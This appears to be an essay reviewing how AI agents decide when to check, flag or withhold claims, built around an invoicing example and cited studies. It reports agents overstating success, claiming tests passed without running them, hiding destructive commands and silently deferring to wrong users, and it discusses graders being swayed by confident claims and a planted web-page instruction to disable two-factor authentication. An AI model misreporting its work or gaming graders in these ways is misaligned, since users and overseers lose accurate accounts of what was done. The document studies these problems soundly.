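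The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

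This didn't obviously harm the software. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and so did their rate of follow-up fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so other companies may see smaller shifts.

An agent's flags compete for a reviewer's limited attention. If she can do 20 checks a day and her agents send her 60, a new flag either displaces another check or goes unread. If she checks it, she may miss an error she would have found in that time. An agent that knows she has a long queue should do more of the checking itself, even if each check takes it somewhat more work than it would take her. It should also put the most important flag first, or hold back new work until she has caught up. He et al. recommend that companies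 plan review capacity as carefully as output and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

### Making the user's check easier

Instead of only asking the user to check a claim, the agent can prepare the check so that she has little left to do. It can give her the exact command to run, the page to open or the sentence to read. In Pyae's survey, people asked for sources more than anything else when they said what would make them more confident without double-checking.

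The agent could write to the developer: "I can't reach the live database. Could you run the attached script there? It changes nothing and should print 4,000. Any other number means some invoices are missing." She then knows what to do, that it is safe, and which result would prove the claim wrong. The agent should prepare a command for the user only if it can't run the command itself.

An excerpt is probably better than a link for the office manager. Since nine of the ten specialists who had full citations didn't set out to check any, she is unlikely to search a 60-page supplier's guide. The agent can quote the line about file formats and give the page number, the guide's date and the supplier's phone number. With the page number, she can check the next paragraph, which may contain an exception.

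In the cost model, the user's own check costs £20. Reducing that to £2 lowers the average cost of flagging a £2,000 risk to a novice only from £159 to £154. But if the easier check also raised the share of users who check from 30 to 60 percent, the average cost would fall to £106. Most of the benefit would therefore come from checks that people would otherwise skip. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, gives some reason to expect such an increase. It reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to corroborate.

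A prepared check can also mislead the user. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), an experiment on how non-experts check AI answers, a model wrote six research suggestions for each question. When the AI's answer was wrong, experts judged that at least one of the six would probably help a person find the right answer, but often fewer than half would. An agent that misunderstood the discount rule will suggest checking the arithmetic. An agent should therefore say what it assumed ("I applied the discount after tax") as well as what to run, so the user can notice a mistake that the suggested check wouldn't reveal.

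### People who never see the flag

Four thousand customers will receive the invoices, and none of them will read the agent's report. If the office manager overlooks the flag, each customer will get a total with no warning that it is unchecked. Printing "nobody has checked this total" on every invoice would be accurate, but customers would reasonably ask why the company had sent it. When a claim goes straight to outsiders, the agent should assume that nobody will act on a flag, and either check the claim or withhold it.

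In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, language models rewrote specialists' records about cancer patients in plain language for the patients. Prompting the models to follow a particular style made the documents more readable and improved their scores on automatic measures. But experts found at least one critical error in 10 of 25 documents written with the style prompt, compared with 5 of 25 written without it. The sample is small, and the study counted errors, not failures to flag unverified claims. Still, a patient can't tell that the more readable version is less reliable, so someone who can judge its accuracy has to check it before she receives it.

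Flags can also disappear when someone shortens a report. A colleague might reduce the agent's flag about last year's guide to "Supplier accepts old format", and a director who reads that would have no reason to call anyone to check. If each summary keeps a flag 70 percent of the time, which is only a guess, about a third of flags remain after three successive summaries.

Careful wording can make a flag harder to lose. If the agent writes "The supplier accepts the old format, though I have not checked", someone summarizing it might drop the second half and leave an unsupported claim. "Last year's guide lists the old format" stays true when copied alone, and "last year's" may prompt a reader to ask about this year. The agent can also put the flag in the file that people will use, not just in a covering message.

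It is safer still to arrange the work so that a missed flag does little harm. The agent can leave the invoices as drafts until the office manager approves them. If she never reads the flag, the customers get their invoices late, but not wrong ones. This protects them only if she looks at a few drafts before she approves the invoices.

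## How well current agents choose their checks and report them

The office manager can leave the one-minute test to the agent only if the agent will run it. To rely on the agent's flags, she must also be able to rely on the claims it leaves unflagged. So the agent has to choose its checks sensibly and report them accurately. Researchers have mostly studied these abilities separately, the first by observing how models decide whether to search, test or ask, and the second by comparing agents' reports with the logs of their work.

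### Deciding when to search

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on the same tasks with no tool, with a required tool, and with an optional tool. In the main task, the tool was web search, and the models described 500 things people had mentioned in real chatbot conversations. Another language model scored each description for factual accuracy from 0 to 1.

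The researchers had each model's answers with and without a search, so they could also work out the best possible policy, which is to search only when it improves the answer. The percentages in the table are each policy's search rate.

| Model | Never searching | Always searching | Model's own choice | Best possible policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
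| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Mistral never searched, although searching would have helped it a great deal, and Llama searched every time. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as the best policy but scored no better than if it had never searched, so it probably searched for many of the wrong things.

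The best policy is an unfair standard because it chooses between two answers using the results of both. GPT-5.5's answers also vary between runs, so picking the better of two would raise its score even if searching had no effect. The model's true shortfall is therefore probably smaller than the one in the table.

Searching can also make an answer worse, so an agent that looks up everything can lose accuracy as well as time. Without searching, GPT-OSS-120B did poorly or moderately well on 350 of the 500 descriptions, and searching moved 44 percent of those into a higher band. It did well on the other 150, but searching moved 32 percent of those into a lower band.

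The researchers also asked the models whether they needed help. GPT-5.5 overestimated its need in some cases and underestimated it in others, and it sometimes searched after answering that it needed no help. GPT-OSS-120B judged its need fairly well but was poor at choosing the searches that would improve its answers. When searches were limited, the models often exceeded the limit or failed to save searches for the questions where searching would help most.

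Several models also used a calculator poorly, though it should be an easier tool to use well because it is free and always gives the same result. They used it for nearly every multiplication, including ones they could do without it. On word problems with large numbers, Llama used the calculator 97 percent of the time and solved only 2 percent of the problems. When it could use the calculator on only a fifth of the problems, it solved 14 percent. Llama often failed to use the calculator's results properly.

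Wu and colleagues then trained a small program to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would fail without help. Using these predictions to decide when to search raised Mistral's score from 0.70 to 0.79. It also cut Qwen3-30B-IT's search rate from 95 to 68 percent while lowering its score only from 0.82 to 0.81. So a model's internal activity can help predict when it needs help, even when the model's own tool use doesn't reflect that need. But the program lowered Mistral's score on the word problems from 0.51 to 0.43. Predicting whether a tool would help was harder, since that also depends on what the tool returns.

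Every error counted equally in these tasks, so the results don't show whether a model would search more carefully for a tax rate on four thousand invoices than for the year a supplier was founded.

### Giving the agent the probabilities

A model might choose checks badly because it can't weigh the drawbacks of checking against the risks of not checking, or because it doesn't know those risks. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) separates these explanations with a simple game. One of three boxes contains a prize. The player can pick a box immediately or look inside one first, but each look shrinks the prize. A player who is 70 percent sure of a box should pick it if a look would leave 60 percent of the prize, but should look first if it would leave 90 percent.

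A small model, Qwen3-8B, played 100 of these games. It followed the best strategy in 94 of them when the researchers gave it the probability that each box held the prize, but in only 23 when they didn't. The lower figure is unsurprising, because nobody could reliably find the best strategy without the probabilities. The model also needed its step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers switched that off, it followed the best strategy in only 20 games, even with the probabilities.

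An agent first has to estimate the probabilities. On a set of obscure factual questions, a model's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of about 62 percentage points. The researchers reduced this gap to about 3 points by adjusting the stated confidence to match how often the model had been right on earlier questions. They then let the model decide whether to look up each of 1,000 answers, and gave it a smaller reward for correct answers it had looked up.

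| Policy | Looked up | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never look up | 0% | 23% | 0.226 |
| Always look up | 100% | 58% | 0.213 |
| Model decides | 61% | 50% | 0.283 |
| Model decides with the adjusted probabilities | 65% | 51% | 0.293 |

The probabilities helped much less here than in the game. The model was already doing better than either fixed policy, and the adjusted figures were only estimates. But the probabilities did make the model respond more to the cost of a lookup, so it looked up more answers when that was low and fewer when it was high.

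The third task was closer to an agent's usual work. The model had to read a data file without knowing its exact format. It could test one feature of the format at a time, or write the code and run it. Tests and runs both reduced the reward, and the researchers varied the size of a run's penalty relative to a test's. After ordinary training on the task, the model always tested before its first run, even when running the code first would have reduced the reward less. When it also received format probabilities estimated from the file's name, it sometimes ran the code first, and it did so more often when the penalty for a run was relatively small.

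This raised the average reward from 0.259 to 0.268, while accuracy fell from 99.7 to 99.1 percent. The change is worthwhile only if the reward reflects how much harm an error would do. If each error sent out four thousand wrong invoices, the company would probably prefer the extra tests.

The experiment varied the cost of checking but kept the value of a correct answer, before subtracting that cost, the same. It supports the earlier suggestion that the invoicing agent estimate the risk from how often similar repairs have failed.

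### Asking more when more is at stake

Dong and colleagues ran the only one of these experiments on choosing checks that varied both the stakes and the burden of a check. Their agent questions the user only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden. To estimate the benefit, the agent gives a probability to each thing the user might want, or each disease the patient might have. It then writes a few possible questions and predicts how the likely answers to each would change those probabilities.

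The researchers tested this approach with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old. They compared it with agents that asked no questions, asked a fixed number, or stopped when they felt confident enough. The tasks included shopping requests with some details removed, such as "buy a t-shirt" without a size or colour. The office manager's request to "fix the totals" is similar because it doesn't say how the company applies discounts.

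The results support the method more than the models' own judgement, because the method does the calculation for them. The method also values questions one at a time, so it can miss pairs that are useful together.

The evidence on stakes is limited too. It comes from comparing the animal-guessing game with the diagnosis task, which was worth ten times as many points. These tasks differ in much more than their stakes, so an agent might ask more questions about the patient for reasons other than the larger reward. A fairer test would keep the same patient and change only the harm a wrong diagnosis would do.

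The agent also had to either ask another question or commit to an answer, so it couldn't say, "This is probably flu, but I haven't ruled out pneumonia."

### Mistaking a judgement for something a test can settle

Before choosing a check, an agent has to know whether any fixed check could settle the question. Suppose a company requires payment reminders to go out within 30 days and in an appropriate tone. An agent can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but checking the tone needs judgement. If the agent tests the tone by searching for the word "please", rude reminders can pass, and the agent may report in good faith that every reminder follows the rule.

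In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) tested whether models can tell conditions that a fixed check can settle from those that need judgement. Four models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. They did much worse on 73 conditions taken from rules for an AI agent, 24 of which needed judgement. GPT-4o wrongly classified 71 percent of those 24 as conditions a fixed check could settle, compared with 62 percent for Claude Sonnet, 46 percent for Llama 3.1 70B and 29 percent for Claude Opus.

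The sample is so small that each condition changes a model's result by about 4 percentage points. A language model also helped assign the correct answers, so some apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements. The exact rates and the ranking of the models are therefore uncertain.

A company can't solve the problem by choosing the most cautious model either. On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which regulates American brokers, GPT-4o almost never labelled a matter of judgement as something a fixed check could settle, but it wrongly labelled 74 percent of the checkable conditions as needing judgement. Rhodes suggests that rules for agents seem mechanical because they mention data fields such as "customer_consent_logged". A field can record that someone gave consent without showing that they understood what they were agreeing to.

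Asking several models is of limited help. When all four models agreed that a fixed check could settle a condition, they were right 97 percent of the time on the regulations but only 83 percent on the agent's rules, where they tended to make the same mistake. So Rhodes recommends writing the proposed check and testing it. The check should read only data that the agent can't alter, and its result should change when the relevant facts change.

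This kind of mistake can also lead to missing flags, because an agent that assumes its test covered the whole rule has no reason to mention that nobody has judged the tone of the reminders.

### What agents claim in their reports

Yang and colleagues found that more than one in three reports were faulty. They randomly sampled 500 sessions between developers and coding agents and took one report from each where they could, which left 435 after exclusions. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the conversation and the agent's log up to that point, and another verified the judgements. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted something specific that went beyond the records.

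At least one such claim appeared in 162 reports (37 percent), and 100 of those had two or more. A claim didn't count just because a test was missing, so the figure may leave out some claims that a careful agent would have flagged. The developers had also chosen to publish their logs, so these sessions may not be typical. The figure covers the whole sample, so we can't use it to compare how accurately different models report.

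The researchers examined a separate set of 339 claims to learn what kinds of claim go wrong. Users had challenged these claims, and agents had then admitted they were wrong or unsupported. A few claims belong to more than one category.

| Problem | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69%) | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong place. |
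| Misreported observation | 45 (13%) | A code checker's message "No fixes applied" became "All clean" in the report, although the message can appear alongside errors. |
| Faulty explanation | 42 (12%) | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without ruling out the others. |
| Evidence credited to the wrong thing | 28 (8%) | An agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for the old version. |

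Only 21 of the 339 claims misreported the result of a check. Far more often, the agent did real work but overstated what it showed. In 56 cases, it treated an edit or a limited check as proof that something else worked. The office manager therefore learns more by asking which invoices the agent tested, and whether it used the version of the code that will produce tonight's invoices, than by asking whether it ran the test, since it may truthfully answer yes.

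These proportions cover only mistakes that users noticed. A user soon discovers that a "finished" feature doesn't work, but may never notice a wrong explanation of why an old fault occurred. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims than of those users noticed.

After a user challenged a claim, dealing with it took another 4.3 messages from the user on average. The agent also spent an average of 12.7 more minutes responding and running tools, though the median was 5.6 minutes. The loss from a false report should include this time, even if the user finds the problem before it does any other harm.

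Another model can catch many of these claims by comparing the report with the log. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra only to look for unfaithful claims, it caught 60 percent of them, and 79 percent of its alarms were correct. They then built a detector that used the same model but gave it instructions based on the kinds of problem in the table. The detector caught 87 percent, and 91 percent of its alarms were correct. This test covered 2,356 claims in 409 reports.

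These results are much better than those described earlier for models that reviewed finished code. The tasks are different, but one likely reason is that the log contains evidence that the report's author may have overlooked or misread. An agent's developer could run such a review before the user sees the report. The review can show that the agent never asked whether the supplier still accepts the old format, though it can't establish whether the supplier does.

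### Claims of success and admissions of failure

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the harder job of building or improving other AI agents. The coding agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6. The researchers compared the coding agents' final reports with their actions, their files and the feedback they had received.

| | Building a new agent | Improving an existing agent |
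|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 42 | 19 |
| Reports that claimed completion | 23 | 17 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 6 | 3 |
| Reports that admitted partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Of these, contradicted by the records | 0 | 0 |

So the records contradicted 9 of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. If the two kinds of report were equally unreliable, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time. That calculation assumes the reports are independent, but the same five models wrote all of them. Even if the records contradicted 13 percent of all such admissions, a sample of 21 would contain no contradictions about one time in twenty.

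Still, the result suggests that users can give more weight to an agent's admission that work is unfinished than to its claim that everything is done. Flags are similar admissions, so users may also have more reason to trust a flag than a report without one.

Four of the six contradicted reports about new agents said that code worked or that the builder had verified it, although the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that a program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The invoicing agent would make the same mistake if it tested the repair, tidied the code and reported the earlier test as if it covered the final version. It could avoid this by running the one-minute test again after its last edit.

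In another case, Qwen3.6 called its work complete and validated, although both practice cases had scored 5 out of 100 in the latest feedback. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, but one of them had scored 36 and 22 according to its own records. It also left out four tasks on which the delivered version did worse. The error about the zero scores understated the agent's success, so not every mistake in these reports made the work look better.

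The records contradicted about 15 percent of these reports, while Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37 percent of the reports they studied. The lower rate doesn't show that the builders were more honest, because their audit counted only contradictions with the records, while the other study also counted claims that went beyond them. The builders' audit also passed reports that accurately described the practice cases, even if the delivered agent failed on new ones, as many did. Across 50 attempts to build a new agent, the average score on new cases was 11 out of 100.

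In a third set of tasks, the builders added features to existing agents and delivered 33 modified versions. When they ran, 13 of them also made false claims, each reporting at least one result that its own records contradicted. One said it had applied a change exactly once when it hadn't applied it at all.

A smaller experiment compared commercial products directly. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave 14 combinations of model and software six small coding jobs, three times each. One count covered runs in which the agent:

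- claimed that tests passed without running any
- ran a destructive command and never mentioned it
- edited files and then said almost nothing.

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, had one of these faults in 5 of its 18 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2 of 18. Most of the other combinations had none. The paper counts the three faults together, so these figures don't show how many runs included a false claim about tests. The difference between 5 and 2 could easily be due to chance.

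Parikh found clearer differences when a user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. Claude Code mentioned the contradiction or refused to go along in all six of its replies. OpenAI's Codex went along silently in all six. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along silently in three of six replies in Gemini CLI, but in all six in another program, OpenCode. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the software around a model can affect its replies, so a company should test the whole product it plans to use.

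### How training could encourage over-claims

Developers often train agents by having them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that a grader scores highly. The grader may be a set of tests, a person or another language model. This training makes rewarded behaviour more common, even when it is not what the developer wanted.

Suppose an agent has failed at a job. If it admits this, it earns nothing. If it claims success, the grader discovers the failure 70 percent of the time and awards nothing, but otherwise believes the report and awards one point. The false claim earns 0.3 points on average, so training would encourage it. If the grader also deducted half a point for each false claim it discovered, the average would fall to −0.05, and admitting failure would score higher.

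Training could also discourage accurate flags. Suppose the agent's repair works, and a grader gives a full point to a report that says so but only 0.9 to one that adds, "I have not tested invoices in other currencies." The second report is more useful, but the agent would learn to leave the flag out.

Some evidence supports parts of this explanation. Yang and colleagues cite research showing that a confident closing statement can sway language models used as graders. They also describe Qwen-AgentWorld, an AI system that predicted what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores without making the predictions more accurate. Other graders are harder to fool. In one test, an answer written to persuade but containing no useful information won less than 1 percent of comparisons.

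Such rewards may have caused the over-claims in real agents' reports, but this is still a hypothesis. It is consistent with two findings. All nine contradicted builder reports claimed completion, and a large share of the claims that users challenged overstated success. But users are much less likely to challenge an agent for being too modest, so that share partly reflects which mistakes they complain about.

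Agents could also over-claim for other reasons. An agent may lose track of which version it tested in a long job. In one of the contradicted builder reports, GPT-5.5 described changes from a later version that it hadn't delivered, which looks more like confusion than an attempt to impress a grader. An agent may also have learned from human writing that work reports usually end with good news.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by training two copies of a model on the same tasks and checking only one copy's reports against its logs. If that copy made fewer false claims while completing as many tasks, rewards that don't depend on accuracy would seem to be a large part of the problem. Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the report separately from the work, so that an agent can earn credit for an honest account of a failed job.

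Such training could also teach an agent to report almost nothing if it punished false claims but ignored missing information. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest comparing overstated, accurate and excessively hedged reports of the same work. Training against an imperfect detector could also teach the agent to make the kinds of false claim that the detector misses.

### Testing both abilities together

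None of these studies varies both the stakes and how hard it is to check while measuring both checks and flags. Dong and colleagues varied both, but their agents couldn't flag an answer as unverified. The studies of agents' reports measured what agents claimed but varied neither. The earlier experiment on saved memories varied the size of the loss and let an agent check or abstain, but the agent couldn't flag an answer.

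Researchers could run a combined experiment by giving an agent the same unconfirmed claim in four versions of the invoicing job. The check would cost either 50 pence or £300, and an error either £2,000 or £20,000. They would tell the agent both costs and let it check the claim, flag it, state it plainly or withhold it.

With the earlier figures and an expert user, the agent should make the 50p check whether an error costs £2,000 or £20,000. When the check costs £300, it should flag the claim if an error costs £2,000 and check it if an error costs £20,000. An agent that always checks would fail one of the four versions, and an agent that always flags would fail three.

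The researchers would then compare the agent's report with the log. In some runs, they could make the check return no result, for example by having the supplier never reply. An agent that chooses its checks well might still write that the supplier accepts the format when it has only sent an email.

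## Fixed rules or case-by-case judgement

A company could tell its invoicing agent to weigh the effort of each check against the harm an error would do, or it could set fixed rules, such as "always run the code before you report a repair". AI developers face the same choice when they decide how their models should behave, and two have published their answers.

### What OpenAI asks for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the October 2025 version, a model that lacks confidence in an answer should use a tool to gather more information, hedge, or explain that it can't answer confidently. It should leave out uncertain details that the answer doesn't need. OpenAI adds that this is especially important when the stakes are high, but doesn't explain how to choose among the options. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later updates. The more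 recent, in August 2026, added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

The examples in the October version show more clearly what OpenAI wants. Two of them include an MD5 hash, which is a code that a program computes from a piece of text.

| Request | Answer OpenAI approves | Answer OpenAI rejects |
|---|---|---|
| The population of Paraguay | An estimate from a web search, with its source | A figure from memory, credited to the 2022 census |
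| The MD5 hash of "hello" | The correct hash from memory, because it is all over the web | Any other hash |
| The MD5 hash of "gremlin" | "I'm not sure", with advice to use a dedicated tool | A wrong hash, with or without "I believe" |
| A poem whose lines have exactly 9 or 13 syllables | The poem, with a note that the user may want to double-check the count | The poem without the note |
| What the pill in a blurry photo is for | A request for the name on the label | "It looks like ibuprofen" |

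In the Paraguay example, OpenAI clearly expects the model to check. The rejected answer gives its source and the year, but that doesn't excuse the model from searching for something newer. By the same standard, the invoicing agent shouldn't just flag last year's supplier guide as old if it could download this year's.

The Paraguay example also shows a weakness of rules, since a model can follow a rule to search and still miss a problem in the results. The figure from the search is 14 percent higher than the one from the census. A country is unlikely to grow that much in two or three years, so the sources probably disagree, but the approved answer doesn't mention this.

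Sending the user to a dedicated tool for the "gremlin" hash makes sense if the model can't run programs, but an agent with a terminal could compute the hash itself in less than a second. The example leaves out which tools the model has, so an agent that copied the approved answer could give the user work the agent should have done.

The poem is harder to defend because an agent could count the syllables itself, perhaps with a pronunciation dictionary, with less effort than the user. Little depends on the count, though, and she can check it on her fingers. According to the approved note, the model "tried to make sure" of the count, so she can't tell whether it counted anything.

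OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes. A confident right answer is best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A model can't decide when to hedge from this ranking alone, because it doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than the next. Suppose a hedged right answer scores 3 points, no answer 2 and a hedged wrong answer 1. Hedging is then better than not answering if the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. If a hedged wrong answer scores minus 10 instead, the ranking stays the same, but the model needs to be more than 92 percent likely to be right.

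Some other passages come closer to requiring the model to try to find an answer before admitting ignorance. In an example with a difficult maths problem, OpenAI treats "This question is too hard for me" as a violation, but a failed attempt with an offer to continue as only a minor issue.

OpenAI also tells models that before asking what a user meant, they should look in files or on the web, then weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. This is similar to the reasoning in the cost model, but OpenAI applies it to what the user wants, not to whether a factual claim is true.

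According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a good rule should let a reader take a realistic request and write an answer that another reader would recognise as clearly inside or outside the rule. The choice between using a tool, hedging and declining doesn't meet this standard. One reader might want the agent to ask the supplier about the file format, another might think a flag is enough, and both could quote the same sentence in support.

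### Whether Anthropic asks for a check

In its constitution, Anthropic asks its models to be calibrated and not to deceive, but an agent can do both without checking anything. An agent is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it gives each of a hundred untested code fixes a 90 percent chance of working, and ninety work. The agent is calibrated, and if it also writes "I have not run the code", it has not deceived anyone.

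The constitution's description of honesty as continually tracking the truth gives the agent a reason to check claims, but it doesn't specify which ones to check or how thoroughly, so the agent has to judge that for itself.

This fits the company's general approach. Anthropic mostly prefers to develop a model's judgement, and compares the model to an experienced professional whom people trust to work without a rigid checklist. It thinks rules make the most sense in three situations:

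- when errors are so severe that people need to be able to predict and evaluate what the model does
- when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough
- when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model.

All three can apply to an agent deciding whether to check a claim. The comparison with professionals also supports rules more than it first seems to. Even experienced airline pilots go through a checklist before take-off. Brown's surgeon knew which kidney to remove but still had to look at the records.

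### An agent can estimate its way out of a check

The main objection to case-by-case judgement is that the agent itself estimates how likely it is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do and how much trouble a check would be. If it leans a little in its own favour each time, it can justify skipping almost any check.

If a rejected file would cost the company £20,000 and the user is a novice, asking the supplier costs £400 on average under the cost model and flagging the format costs £1,527, so the agent should clearly ask. But the agent might estimate the chance of an error at 5 percent instead of 10, the loss at £10,000 instead of £20,000, and the cost of the query itself at £400 instead of £300. Asking would then seem to cost £425 on average and flagging £387, so the agent would write a flag. Each estimate would be off by at most a factor of two, and the user would see only a flag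 that looks reasonable.

This can happen even if the agent isn't lazy. Its training may have rewarded finishing quickly, and its provider may pay for the computing while the user bears the consequences of mistakes. Current agents also often misjudge when a search would help and overstate what they have established.

Even an agent with no such bias can underestimate the risk, because the mistake that makes a claim wrong can also make the agent confident in it. If the agent misunderstands the discount rule, it won't see much reason to ask about discounts.

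The agent may also know little about the stakes. One reason OpenAI gives for explicit policies is that a model rarely knows the user's full situation, what will happen to its answer, or which safeguards exist outside the model. For example, an agent might assume that somebody reviews the invoices before they go out, while everyone at the company assumes the agent has already checked them.

This objection is strongest where the options are fairly close, and it has little force against the one-minute test. If faulty code would cost £2,000, the agent would have to underestimate the expected loss by a factor of 320 before a bare assertion looked better than running the test. The test is better than a flag at any estimate. An agent that weighed its options honestly would therefore run the test every time, so a rule requiring it would not make the agent's choices worse, and anyone could see from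 the log whether the agent had followed the rule.

Someone can also exploit the agent's estimates. Suppose an email that seems to come from the supplier gives new bank details and warns that a late payment will stop deliveries. An agent that weighs each case may decide that the email is probably genuine and that a delay would be expensive. A fraudster can write the email to produce that conclusion. A rule against paying into a new account until someone has phoned the supplier on a known number works however persuasive the email is.

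In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks a model to follow the security instructions on a company web page that an attacker has altered. In the approved reply, the model points out that the instructions to turn off two-factor authentication are unusual and asks the user to confirm them. This works because the attacker asked for something strange. A subtler attacker might ask for a change that looks normal, which is a reason to require confirmation for every change to security settings.

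### What fixed rules get wrong

A rule strict enough to stop an agent from making excuses for not checking also wastes effort on claims that hardly matter. Suppose the company tells its agent to ask the supplier before sending any file. The agent sends fifty small files a month, each with a 10 percent chance of a rejection that would lose the company £100. At £300 a question, the company would spend £15,000 a month to prevent about £475 of losses.

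Rules also don't cover dangers that nobody thought of. A list of risky actions might include payments, deletions and emails to customers, but not a change in how the code writes dates. If a supplier's system then reads 3 April as 4 March, it might cancel an order because the order appears to be a month old. An agent that only consults the list won't notice that the supplier's system relies on the date, but one with good judgement might.

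An agent can also follow a rule without achieving the rule's purpose. It could satisfy "always run a test" with a test that checks only whether the program starts. If the rule names a specific test, the agent may run that test even in the rare case where doing so emails real customers.

Anthropic also worries that if developers trained a model to recommend professional help whenever someone discussed emotions, even when this didn't help the person, the model might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Anthropic describes this as its present understanding, so it is a hypothesis about how training generalises. A rule to flag every unverified claim could similarly teach an agent that flagging protects it, and the agent might then flag claims it could easily check. Anthropic tries to avoid such effects by using few rules and explaining the reasons for them.

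Rules go out of date too. OpenAI once advised its models to show their work before answering difficult calculations, but found that newer models learn this in training. A rule about which checks take little effort would go out of date even faster, because that depends on the agent's tools.

### A mixed policy

Neither fixed rules nor case-by-case judgement works well alone, and OpenAI already combines them. It has hard rules that users can't override, defaults that they can, and lists of considerations for cases in between. It is also stricter about actions than about claims. Nobody can override its guidance on irreversible actions, which suggests backups and dry runs. Its guidance on expressing uncertainty has the lowest level of authority, so the context of a conversation can override it. This difference makes sense when a person reads a claim before anyone acts on it, but less sense when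 an agent acts on its own claims.

A similar mixture for checking and flagging could have four parts:

1. The agent always runs a check that is already at hand, takes little effort and has no harmful side effects.
2. If an error would do severe harm and the user can't check the claim, the agent checks or withholds it. A flag isn't enough.
3. Between these, the user or the operator (the company that sets up the agent) chooses how much checking the agent does.
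4. The agent records which checks it skipped and why.

The company should define "little effort" in advance, for example as less than a minute and less than £1, with no new permissions and no messages to anyone. It should also cap the total time and spending for the job, since hundreds of small checks add up. Under this rule, an agent with a terminal would compute the "gremlin" hash and count the syllables in the poem.

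An agent has to consider what a check reveals to others, as well as how long it takes. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether she qualifies for an American tax credit and gives her social security number. A web page offers instant verification through a link that would contain her number and income. Opening the link would take a second but could expose her private information. In the approved response, the agent looks for official guidance instead.

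The rule on severe harm depends on who decides what counts as severe. If the agent decides, it can again excuse itself from checking. The company could instead write a short list of severe harms, such as injury, any loss above £10,000, and mistakes that reach outsiders and can't be undone. The agent would still have to recognise when a job falls under the list, but someone else could check that decision more easily than an estimate of probability. The user shouldn't be able to relax this rule when other people would bear the loss, such as a supplier whose production line would stop.

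This rule applies only when the user can't check the claim, because a flag may be enough to protect a user who can. The person with the blurry photo can read the label on the pill bottle, so the model can ask for the drug's name instead of refusing to help. A house buyer who can't afford a second survey can't easily check the first, and the law protected Mrs Smith for much the same reason.

An agent that follows a rule based on severity will sometimes waste money guarding against unlikely errors. Suppose a rejected file would cost £20,000, the agent estimates a 1 percent chance of rejection, and a paper order would cost £500. Sending the file has an expected loss of £200, but under the rule the company pays £500. If the true chance of rejection is 10 percent, the expected loss is £2,000. The rule is worthwhile if the agent's estimate has more than about a one-in-six chance of being this far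 off. Following it seems a reasonable precaution for an agent with no record of accurate estimates.

### Letting the user set the level

When a claim is hard to check and a mistake wouldn't cause severe harm, people can reasonably disagree about whether the agent should check it or flag it. One office manager would rather have a quick report on the invoices with a few flags, while another would wait until morning for a thorough one. The agent can't tell from the invoices which report its manager would want.

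OpenAI proposes a way to record such preferences, although it designed the method for an agent's actions in general. The agent and the user agree on a scope covering what the agent may do, what it may spend and when it must stop and ask. The record has fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost. In one example, an agent planning a business trip to London confirms a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours before it books anything.

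The office manager could write: "Spend up to £50 on checks and finish by six. Ask me before you contact a supplier." She can set these limits without estimating any probabilities. If the agent thinks it is worth paying £300 to ask the supplier a question, it has to ask her first, because OpenAI wants an agent to respect the agreed limits even when exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest. The person who will pay the £300 then decides whether it is too much.

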